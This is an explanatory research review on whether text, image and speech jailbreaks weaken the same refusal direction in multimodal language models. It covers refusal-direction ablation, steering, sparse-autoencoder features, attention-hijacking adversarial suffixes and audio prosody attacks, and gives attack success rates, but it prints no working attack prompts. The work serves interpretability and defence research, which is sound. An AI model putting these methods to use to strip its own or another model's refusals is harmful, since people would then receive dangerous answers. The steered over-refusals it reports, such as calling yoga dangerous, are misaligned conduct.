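# Do text, image and audio jailbreaks suppress the same refusal features?

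## How do text, images and speech reach the part of a model that refuses?

Most chat models refuse to explain how to break into a stranger's phone, because their developers trained them to refuse requests of that kind. A jailbreak is an input designed to get the harmful answer anyway. The first jailbreaks were text, because chat models accepted only text. Many models now also take images and speech, and attackers have found jailbreaks in all three modalities, or kinds of input.

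Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activations, called the refusal direction, whose removal makes the model refuse less. Adversarial text, images and speech may all get past refusal by weakening activation along this direction, or each may do so differently. If they all weaken it, a defence that protects it could work against all three.

Refusal is weaker outside text. *MMAligner* (2026) tested four open models on the same unsafe requests, once as text alone and once with images, and found that their refusal rate was 31.61 percentage points lower on average with images. Two of them, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, refused fewer than 5% of the requests with images. Refusal rates also fell for two closed models, from 83% to 57% and from 69% to 47%. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that adding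 even a blank image to harmful text raised the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B by 28.13%.

### One request, three routes

Qwen2.5-Omni is a convenient example because a single network inside it handles text, images and speech. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes the model's parts.

Suppose a user types the request about the phone. A tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 151,643 entries. Each token has a learned vector, called its embedding. The embeddings go in order into the language backbone, the text model that writes the answer. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the backbone has 28 layers. The model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector, computes an update from it and adds that update back. The vector's value for one token at one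 layer is called an activation. Layers also use a mechanism called attention to move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

The software wraps the user's message in a fixed template that ends with a marker opening the assistant's turn. The template's final token is the last prompt token. The model generates the first word of its answer from the activation at that token, after attention has had 28 layers to gather relevant information from the rest of the prompt. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, checked how well that first word distinguishes refusals from compliant answers. In their stored Qwen2.5-Omni answers, all 300 refusals opened with "I'm", and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". Most of the experiments on refusal therefore measure activations at the last prompt token.

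Now the user sends a screenshot of the same sentence. A vision encoder, a separate network of about 675 million parameters, cuts the picture into patches 14 pixels wide and turns each patch into a vector. A small network called the projector then merges every two-by-two block of vectors into one that the backbone can read. A square image 448 pixels on a side makes 1,024 patches and leaves 256 vectors. The backbone gives these vectors no special treatment. In the closely related Qwen2.5-VL models, image vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026).

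Spoken aloud, the request takes a similar path. The software turns the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each band of pitch carries over time, and an audio encoder produces roughly one vector for every 40 milliseconds. Four seconds of speech become about a hundred vectors, where the typed sentence needed perhaps a dozen. Nobody hands the backbone a transcript. (Some speech models do include one. DeSTA2.5, which Foo and Lee also tested, adds a transcript to the audio vectors.)

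*Under the Skin* (2026) gives the general design in symbols. Each modality has an encoder ε and a projector π, which turn an input x into vectors v = π(ε(x)). The language model f then maps the whole sequence of vectors to text. The vectors from ε and π don't have to match any word, so an image or a sound can put the language model in states that no typed sentence would reach, which gives an attacker more options.

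Text, image and speech prompts all end at the same last token. That token belongs to the template, so its embedding is identical whether the user typed, photographed or spoke the request. Any difference in its activation comes from earlier positions, which lets researchers compare modalities at this one token. The route is slightly more complicated in newer designs such as Qwen3-VL, where features from three levels of the vision encoder also go straight into the first three layers of the backbone (Qwen Team, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

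### Attached encoders and mixed tokens

Not every multimodal model began as a text model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu et al., 2026) sorts the designs by how early the modalities are combined. In late fusion, builders take a finished text model and attach an encoder to it through a projector, as with LLaVA. Early-fusion models, such as Chameleon and AnyGPT, often turn text, images and sound into tokens in one shared space, and a single transformer learns from the mixture from the start. The paper places Qwen3-VL in a middle group, which keeps separate encoders but trains the backbone jointly on all the modalities.

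According to the same survey, encoders still dominate in models that interpret images, but the distinction between encoder-based and natively multimodal models is becoming less clear. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes Qwen3.5 as trained natively on interleaved text, image and video tokens, even though Qwen3.5 keeps a vision encoder. Early fusion may also become more common because it performs better. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), it beat late fusion in every comparison, though by a smaller margin as the models grew.

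Attaching an encoder to a finished text model makes a shared refusal mechanism plausible, because the backbone could already refuse requests before it received any images. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026), unsafe multimodal examples are hard to collect, so these models typically inherit their safety from the text backbone and get little safety training of their own. The order of training also makes a shared mechanism more plausible. Qwen Team first froze the backbone of Qwen2.5-Omni and trained only the parts that feed it, so at that stage those parts could improve only by producing vectors that the existing text model already handled well.

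*The Alignment Curse* (2026) states this as a theorem for speech. Suppose that text and audio inputs with the same meaning produce activations in the middle and late layers whose distributions differ by less than δ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Then the probabilities of an unsafe answer under the two modalities are also within δ of each other by that measure. The bound is weak when δ is large, and δ has to be measured for each model. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) gives some reason to expect a small δ, with evidence from several models that inputs with similar meanings have nearby representations in the intermediate layers, even across languages and types of data.

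The freeze ends in Qwen2.5-Omni's second training stage, which updates all the parameters on a further 1.2 trillion tokens of image, video and audio data, so whatever the backbone inherited could change. *Projector Is All You Train* (Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff, 2026) compared joint training with training only the projector, on models that take 3D shapes as input. Joint training made the backbone's existing abilities drift, while training only the projector leaves the backbone unchanged by definition. The paper's benchmarks cover language, vision and spatial reasoning, so it is a guess that refusal drifts in the same way. Some later training may instead help preserve refusal across input types. Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a stage that uses the newer model's answers to typed queries as targets for its answers to the same queries in speech. The purpose was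 to improve the answers, but this could also carry refusals over to speech.

Two results count against the idea that text, images and speech easily share a refusal mechanism. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni represent speech in different regions, even though both use the Qwen2.5-7B backbone. In Audio Flamingo 3, a compressing projector places speech far from the refusal boundary set by text training, while in Qwen2.5-Omni speech and text overlap. The evidence is thin because the analysis had 40 prompts that one model complied with and only one that the other did. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) reports that safety training worked best on the combination of modalities it used and much less well on the rest. A single shared mechanism would likely spread the benefit more evenly, although the training may have mostly strengthened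 one path into a shared mechanism.

The argument from inheritance does not apply to models trained on mixed tokens from the start, because they have no earlier text model whose refusals could carry over. A common mechanism could still form, since the same weights process everything, but it would have to develop during the mixed training.

### Six families of attack

Attacks differ in what they change:

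- Optimised text suffixes add a string, often gibberish, that an automated search has selected because it makes a compliant answer more likely.
- Persuasive or role-play text keeps the harmful aim and wraps it in an argument, a persona or a story.
- Images that carry harmful content show the harmful subject or spell out the harmful words, sometimes beside text that reveals very little.
- Pixel-optimised images contain changes computed against a model, often too small for a person to notice.
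- Spoken versions of text put a harmful request, or an existing text jailbreak, into a voice.
- Altered delivery of speech keeps the request and varies the accent, emotion, age or pace of the speaker.

Far more research covers images and video than audio. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) characterises 65 works in full, of which 58 involve images or video and 9 involve audio.

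Altered delivery is the kind of attack least like anything in text, because it can change the model's behaviour while the transcript stays the same. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of audio attack on ten open models. The models gave harmful answers 7.1% of the time to plain harmful speech and 17.6% of the time to spoken text jailbreaks. The rate was 45.8% when the delivery, and in some attempts the language, was varied. An attack counted towards that last figure if any of several attempts worked, so the figure overstates the effect of a single change of voice.

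### Harm not recognised, or refusal blocked

To refuse a request, a model has to represent it as harmful in its activations, and that representation has to raise the refusal signal. An attack can disrupt either step.

Recognizing harm and refusing are separable steps in text models. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues measured activations at two positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. At the last token of the whole prompt, they clustered by whether the model refused. The team also appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. For harmless requests, steering activations along the harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering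 along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

Both kinds of failure occur in text jailbreaks. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured three attacks. Role-play lowered the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Persuasive rewriting lowered the harmfulness signal, and the model complied even though the refusal signal stayed high, which a simple two-step account does not predict.

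Wei and colleagues name two rival explanations for image jailbreaks. In "safety perception failure", the picture stops the model from telling harmful inputs from harmless ones. In "recognize-but-fail-to-refuse", the explanation they favour, the model recognizes the harm but still doesn't refuse. Which explanation an experiment supports may depend on how its inputs were built. Some test sets remove the harmful words from the text and convey them through the picture, so the text is only a question about how to "perform this activity". If the model then complies, the cause could be the milder wording as easily as the image. Other test sets keep the text openly harmful and add a picture, which isolates the picture's effect but covers only attacks of that kind.

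In an exploratory analysis of the speech model Qwen2-Audio, *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a reading along the refusal direction of +0.42 for neutral speech and −0.31 for panicked speech. This drop alone does not show whether panic in the voice masked the harm or the model registered the harm but failed to refuse. Distinguishing the two requires a second reading, along the harmfulness direction. The distinction matters for defence because a defence can use the harmfulness signal to restore refusal only if the model still registers the harm.

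### Three tests of "the same feature"

The loosest test is alignment, meaning whether the changes in activation point in the same direction. For an image, Wei and colleagues define the shift at a given layer as Δh = h(image, text) − h(text), where h is the activation at the last token. Researchers can calculate a similar shift for a text or speech attack and compute its cosine similarity to the image shift. They can also fit a refusal direction separately in each modality and compare the directions. High similarity is only suggestive, because inputs can share a direction for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, D'Incà and colleagues found that even harmless images can push activations along the refusal direction.

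Transfer is a stricter test than similarity. Researchers fit a direction on one modality, remove or add it while the model processes another, and compare the effect with that of a direction fitted on the second modality. Foo and Lee did this with typed and spoken requests in Qwen2.5-Omni, where the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76 at layer 16. Removing the text direction while the model processed speech had 0.99 times the effect of removing the speech direction. Removing the speech direction while it processed text had only 0.73 times the effect of removing the text direction. So directions with a similarity well below 1 can transfer almost completely from one modality to the other, but less well in reverse.

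Mediation is the most demanding test. If an attack works by weakening a feature, restoring that feature while the attack is still in place should restore refusal. Foo and Lee ran a similar test. They removed the refusal direction, which reduced the model's tendency to refuse, as measured at the first word of its answer. They then restored each prompt's original value along that direction, which recovered 95% of the loss. A random direction recovered none. But they had weakened the direction themselves, on plain harmful requests in a synthetic voice. The result links refusal of speech to a direction shared with text, but it doesn't show that any speech jailbreak acts on that direction. The first-word measure is also an imperfect predictor of the full answer. Removing the direction shifted the measure by similar amounts in Qwen2.5-Omni and DeSTA2.5, but it turned 75% of refusals into harmful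 answers in Qwen2.5-Omni and none in DeSTA2.5.

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B that comes closer, because it left the attack in place. Across 63 prompts with jailbreak images, subtracting the average shift that harmless images cause brought the refusal rate to 0.619, compared with 0.159 for a random change of the same size. The random change served as a control, since any large enough disturbance might stop a model from giving a harmful answer. However, the subtraction removed everything that an average image adds, not just its effect on refusal. To show that the attack works through the refusal direction, an experiment would have to restore only that component and leave the rest of the image's influence unchanged.

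## What is the refusal direction, and is refusal one feature or several?

To restore only the refusal component of an activation, researchers first have to find it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gave the method that most later studies follow. Those studies support only part of the title's claim. One direction is often enough to control refusal in a text model, but other directions can control it too, and the representation of harm is at least partly separate from that of refusal.

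### Finding, removing and adding the direction

To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues took harmful instructions from four public test sets and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They used 128 prompts of each kind to compute candidate directions and another 32 of each kind to choose among them.

They ran the model on each prompt and recorded its activations at every layer, at each of the template tokens that follow the user's instruction. For a given layer and token position, call the mean activation μ for the harmful prompts and ν for the harmless ones. The candidate direction is the difference in means:

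r = μ − ν

Prompts differ in topic, length and wording. Averaging over 128 of them cancels much of that variation and leaves mostly what distinguishes the harmful set from the harmless set.

Each combination of layer and token position gives one candidate direction, so a model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160. The team tested every candidate on the validation prompts and kept the one that best removed refusal of harmful prompts and caused refusal of harmless ones, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. Because this method selects for the effect on refusal, the chosen direction may not be the one along which harmful and harmless prompts differ most.

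To ablate the direction, meaning to remove it, the team scales r to length 1, written r̂, and subtracts from each activation x the part that lies along it:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

They remove the component at every layer and every token, so that no layer can write it back for later layers to use. To add the direction, they compute x′ = x + r at every token, but only at the layer r came from.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers instead of thousands, with a mean of (4, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 0) and r̂ is (1, 0). For the activation x = (4, 1), r̂ · x is 4, so ablation subtracts (4, 0) and leaves (0, 1). Ablation also turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), so later layers receive the same input for an average harmful prompt as for an average harmless one. Adding r to the harmless mean (1, 1) gives the harmful mean (4, 1). Both operations change only the first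 number, but ablation reduces it to 0, below the harmless average of 1, so it isn't the exact reverse of addition.

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests made them refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

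One result from the same paper fits less well with the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. The researchers also made the ablation permanent through a mathematically equivalent edit to the models' weights, then tested the edited models on 159 other harmful requests. Qwen 7B gave harmful answers to about three quarters of them, with or without its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation). Llama-2 7B did so for 79.9% without its system prompt but only 22.6% with it, so it could still avoid most harmful answers after losing the direction. Llama-2's system prompt contains safety guidelines, but further tests suggested that the prompt's content alone does not explain the difference between the two model families.

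### Can other directions control refusal?

If removing a direction stops refusal, then refusal depended on that direction, but it may depend on other things as well. Refusal may require several features at once, so that removing any one of them stops it, or a second feature may be able to produce refusal when the first is removed. Studies have found some evidence of both arrangements.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more refusal directions by starting with a random vector and adjusting it step by step, instead of averaging activations. Ablating the vector should make the model answer harmful prompts but barely change its answers to harmless ones, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless prompts. The directions they found removed refusal about as well as the difference in means did, with fewer side effects.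 On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, ablating them caused a 40% smaller loss of accuracy on average than ablating the difference in means.

They then searched for whole regions of directions. They looked for N vectors b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to one another, such that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0,

also controls refusal. The region has the shape of a cone. With two vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), it would be the upper right quarter of the plane, including (1, 1) and (5, 2). The definition excludes negative values of λ because these would push against refusal. Sampling 256 directions from each cone, the team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the weakest directions became less effective as dimensions were added to the cone. Larger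 Qwen models supported larger cones. They may simply have more room, since an activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest.

Two directions can both control refusal even if they are at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. They can also depend on each other. In the two-number example, a later layer might set the second number partly from the first, so ablating the first would also lower the second. Similarly, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

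So they set a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activation and the other at any layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this standard, though each new one tended to be less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of them together worked better than ablating one, and ablating four or more outperformed ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers didn't produce a similar improvement, which suggests that those directions are versions of one feature.

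This is good evidence that more than one mechanism can control refusal, but weaker evidence that ordinary refusals use them all. A search can find a direction that controls refusal when manipulated, even if normal inputs don't affect it. The team also used the difference-in-means direction to generate the example refusals and harmful answers for the search, so every direction was trained to reproduce the same behaviour. They partly addressed the first problem by optimising text suffixes to weaken one of the independent directions. The suffixes did weaken it, and 36% of the attacks succeeded, so an attacker can manipulate that direction through text.

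### Do different kinds of refusal share a direction?

Models also decline harmless requests, such as questions that are too vague or that ask for something a program can't do. If refusal were one feature, all these refusals should use the same direction.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed one direction from each of 11 kinds of prompt, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. On Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several were close to 0. The directions for safety-related prompts were more similar to one another than to those for vague or impossible requests.

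These differences mattered little when the team steered the model by adding a direction. Any of the 11, added strongly enough, made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Differences between directions are hard to detect when the model refuses almost everything, but the team also saw a similar trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals at lower strengths. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. The direction for incomplete requests produced short statements of confusion, while the safety directions produced refusals that mentioned harm and illegality.

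In the ablation tests, by contrast, removing any one of the 11 directions from Gemma eliminated at most 14.1% of its refusals in a common test pool. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds of prompt together eliminated 81.1%. On Llama-3-8B, the best direction from a single kind of prompt eliminated 39.1% and the mixed one 69.5%. On Qwen-7B, the figures were 73.5% and 87.1%.

Mixing the prompts probably averages away what is specific to each kind and keeps what they share. The mixed direction is still one vector, so its success suggests a large common component rather than 11 separate mechanisms. It also means that a direction fitted on a narrow set of prompts can miss much of refusal. The ablation figures are hard to interpret for two reasons. The team fitted each direction on only 32 prompts of each class, a quarter of what Arditi and colleagues used. They also write that removing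 the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% that removal achieved on Gemma in the common pool.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) controlled the wording more closely, using 213 sets of four prompts on matching topics. In each set, the model should refuse one prompt because it can't know the answer and another because the request is unsafe. The other two are lightly edited versions of these that it should answer. Subtracting the model's activations on each edited version from those on its partner removes most of the effect of topic. Across six models, the resulting knowledge and safety directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

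The overlap was asymmetrical. A classifier trained to separate unsafe prompts from their harmless versions was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts, but one trained on the knowledge prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Foo and Lee's text and speech directions transferred unevenly too, so uneven transfer between modalities does not by itself mean that the modalities use different mechanisms.

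A cosine similarity between two directions is meaningful only if it is higher than chance would produce. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity near 0. Chance similarities are much larger between activations at the end of the prompt, because those activations vary in far fewer dimensions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured four models and found that activations at the template token where the reply begins vary in effectively 8 to 15 dimensions. In matched random comparisons at that token, the 95th percentile of similarity was 0.41 in OLMo-3 and 0.51 in Llama-3.1-8B.

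By that rough standard, the similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues report are well above chance, but many of those that Joad and colleagues report may not be. This comparison is only approximate because the models differ. The same caution applies when comparing text, image and speech directions at the last prompt token, where a similarity of 0.4 could mean almost nothing.

### Splitting the direction into smaller features

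A sparse autoencoder offers a more detailed view. It is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Nearly all the a's are 0 for any given activation. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for instance, each activation uses 50 features out of 32,768. People can often name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

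That study compared refusals with wrong answers and split the refusal direction into features for hedging, official language, politeness and apology, among others. Only the feature that produces the opening word of the refusal accounted for the causal effect. A difference in means may therefore partly capture the tone of a refusal. Joad and colleagues likewise found a small core of features common to all their kinds of refusal, along with many that appeared in only one or a few kinds. The shared core would explain why steering with their 11 directions had such similar effects.

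In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested whether harm features drive refusal features. They looked for features that affect refusal in seven categories of harmful request. They classed features that mattered in every category as refusal features, and found 7 in Gemma-2-2B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B. They classed features that mattered in only some categories as harm features. Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing 100 times as many random features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

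This suggests that the representation of harm feeds the refusal signal. About half of the refusal activity remained, however, so these harm features were not its only source. The labels are also imperfect. A feature for harm in general would matter in all seven categories, so the method would count it as a refusal feature.

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found signs of a parallel circuit. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for a small set of features whose removal made the model comply. The search succeeded on 70% of the prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and 33% for Gemma-2-2B. Oddly, most of the features in these sets were inactive on the prompts (77 of 110 in Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma).

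When the team removed only the active features, the number of successes fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though leaving the inactive features in place should have made no difference. They think that removing the active features switches on some of the inactive ones, which then help to restore refusal. They call these "hydra" features, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

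The case for such backups is stronger in Gemma than in Llama. When the team amplified the backup features in Gemma, the model called meditation illegal and declined to discuss it. In Llama, amplifying them mostly produced a confused repetition of "no". Nearly all of Llama's reactivated features activated at the beginning-of-text token, which Yeo and colleagues excluded from their own analysis because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative. Some of the apparent backup in Llama could therefore be a side effect of disturbing the model. The exact counts deserve little weight in either model because, as Prakash and colleagues acknowledge, sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

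### Separating harm from refusal

The models refuse the harmful prompts in Arditi and colleagues' prompt sets and answer the harmless ones, so the difference in means could reflect either the prompts' harmfulness or the models' refusal.

Zhao and colleagues separated harm from refusal by using prompts that models wrongly answer or refuse. They built two reference clusters of activations, one from harmful instructions that the model refused and one from harmless instructions that it answered. They then took harmful instructions that the model answered, and harmless ones that it refused, and measured which cluster each was closer to. An answered harmful instruction should fall near the refused harmful ones if activations track harm, and near the answered harmless ones if they track refusal.

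Zhao and colleagues found that the models encode harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the last token of the whole prompt. They chose these positions because removing the template tokens after the instruction made the models refuse much less, so refusal seemed to form at those tokens. They also checked the neighbouring positions, and prompts grouped by harmfulness in every model only at the last instruction token.

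Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the last instruction token, and took the refusal direction from the last token of the prompt. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to their slides. Yet adding either direction to a harmless instruction made the model refuse it. Arditi and colleagues' addition test therefore can't distinguish a direction for harm from one for refusal.

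A test called reply inversion helps distinguish a direction that represents harmfulness from one that only promotes refusal. The test appends a question about harm to the prompt, and the answer "Certainly", which normally signals compliance, now means that the prompt is harmful. The harmfulness direction switches the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". This is strong evidence that the direction represents harmfulness, because one that only promoted refusal should not make the model say "Certainly".

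The unchanged "No" under the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is the correct answer for a harmless prompt but a model pushed towards refusing might also output it. The harmful prompts help to settle this. Their correct answer is "Certainly", and Zhao and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". A direction that represented harm should have reinforced "Certainly", so this one seems to promote words of refusal whatever they mean in context. When a reader asked what would happen without the forced choice of words, Zhao and colleagues replied that the results would be mixed, and that the model might decline to answer at all or might still output something like "No".

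Experiments on OLMo-3 also suggest that refusal is separate from moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson found that ablating the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% of test requests to none, while the model's score on moral judgments fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. The moral representations formed during the model's initial training on text, whereas the refusal direction appeared mostly in later training. Its cosine similarity to the nearest equivalent in the untuned model was only 0.155.

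Models may represent harm as several features. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* describes subtypes of harm as sharing a structured space without converging on one direction. It also found that a direction can score well by picking up particular words or sentence forms, so a direction fitted on typed prompts might partly track their wording, which would be a problem for tests on images or speech.

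Jailbreaks affect the refusal and harmfulness signals differently. Zhao and colleagues tested optimised suffixes, persuasion and prompt templates, and scored each prompt by which cluster it was closer to. The refusal score was negative overall, meaning the prompts looked like ones the model would answer. The harmfulness score stayed high for some jailbreaks, and the team used this remaining signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. On persuasion prompts for Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

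That detector's success seems to conflict with Chua and colleagues' finding that persuasive rewriting lowers the harmfulness signal. The two teams used different attacks and models, so persuasion may hide harm in some cases and not in others. The signal was more stable when attackers changed the model itself. Zhao and colleagues found that retraining a model to accept harmful instructions left the signal largely unchanged.

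The separation also varies by layer and between the prompt and the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. They also found that under both role-play and persuasive rewriting, one of the two signals was weak at the end of the prompt, but both were strong over the first 32 tokens of the answer, when the model had already begun to comply.

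### Refusal in models that reason first

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so refusal can also form during that reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused.

When the model was steered against refusal but kept its original reasoning, it complied with 39 of the 100 requests. With steering and no reasoning at all, it complied with 70. When it wrote new reasoning under steering, it complied with 94, and it still complied with 48 when the steering was turned off but the new reasoning was kept. The written reasoning can therefore carry part of a refusal or of a decision to comply, even when the activations at the prompt suggest the opposite. The direction still had a strong effect in this model, but only when it could also influence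 the reasoning. Measuring activations only at the last prompt token would miss anything an attack changes afterwards.

### What two attacks could have in common

An attack could lower the harmfulness signal, the common refusal component, a feature specific to one kind of refusal, or several of these at once. Two attacks could share one of these effects but differ in the others.

This already happens among text jailbreaks. Chua and colleagues also measured an attack that disguises the request as computer code, and it lowered both the refusal and harmfulness signals at the end of the prompt. In these measurements, role-play lowered only the refusal signal and persuasive rewriting lowered only the harmfulness signal, so the code attack shares one effect with each of them, but they share neither effect with each other. An image jailbreak could match any of the three, so whether it works "like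 a text jailbreak" depends on which text jailbreak it is compared with.

Around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are hard to tell apart, so an attack that hides harm could look the same as one that blocks refusal. A comparison at layer 27 could separate them. Image and speech studies that each report a single layer may therefore reach different conclusions because they measured different layers, rather than because of modality.

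Because different directions in a cone can each control refusal, a direction fitted on text and one fitted on images could both control it despite having a low cosine similarity, and ablating one could still weaken the other. If each direction also worked in the other modality, that would show only that both modalities can use a common refusal component, not that jailbreaks in both suppress it. A jailbreak image might instead lower the harmfulness signal that feeds into that component.

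Restoring a direction during an attack may also fail to bring refusal back even if the attack suppressed that direction. Arditi and colleagues found early evidence that optimised text suffixes suppress the refusal direction they identified. If an image attack suppressed the same direction and a second, independent one, restoring only the first might not bring refusal back, and the experiment would not reveal the feature that the two attacks share. If restoring the first direction did bring refusal back, the attacks could still differ in how they affect the harmfulness signal.

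## Do different text jailbreaks weaken the same refusal signal?

Several kinds of text jailbreak weaken the same refusal signal, the model's activation along the refusal direction, and a correction computed from one kind of attack often blocks another. But attacks lower this signal in different ways, and some leave it high. Classifiers trained to recognise some attacks also often fail to recognise others.

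### Suffixes that redirect attention

The most detailed evidence concerns optimised suffixes. Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. They tested 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refuses. They ran each instruction unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length to control for the effect of adding text. They then measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last prompt token and the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the unchanged instructions and for those with random suffixes, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

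To find the cause, the team examined the model's attention heads, separate units that can each draw on different earlier tokens. On harmful instructions, the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attend to the instruction. When the adversarial suffix was present, they attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction dropped.

Attention carries information only forwards, so a suffix can change how much information from the harmful words reaches the end of the prompt, but not the activations at those words, which come before it. This may explain an older result that Arditi and colleagues contrast with their own, in which suffixes barely altered the model's representation of harmfulness.

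One suffix on one model is weak evidence. In a later paper, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and tried them on 741 harmful instructions, with further checks on two other models. When they took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens at the end of the prompt, almost all the attacks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped the attacks only occasionally.

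They also tested whether this path is enough to make an attack work. In 300 pairs of attacks on the same instruction, one failed and one successful, they copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

Some suffixes worked on far more instructions than others, and these dominated attention at the last prompt token most strongly. As a group, suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much there as other added text, including a hand-written jailbreak, so hand-written attacks probably rely less on dominating attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues at least halved the suffix attacks' success by suppressing this dominance, with little loss of the model's usefulness, but such a specific defence may do little against a persuasive argument or a role-play prompt.

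### Undoing one attack with another's vector

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared a much wider range of attacks. They applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests on four models. For each of the 12 to 14 types that worked well on a given model, they computed a jailbreak vector:

v = mean of [h(request with jailbreak) − h(request alone)]

Here h is the middle-layer activation at the last token of the instruction. The vectors for different jailbreak types all had positive cosine similarities, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

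These similarities don't by themselves show a common mechanism, because every vector is a difference from the same plain requests, which alone makes the vectors similar. Suppose a, b and c are vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, as random vectors in thousands of dimensions nearly are. Then a − c and b − c have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain −c. Similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 could therefore arise even if the attacks shared nothing except that they move activations away from those of the plain request. The same problem affects comparisons between text and image attacks when both shifts are measured from the same text prompt.

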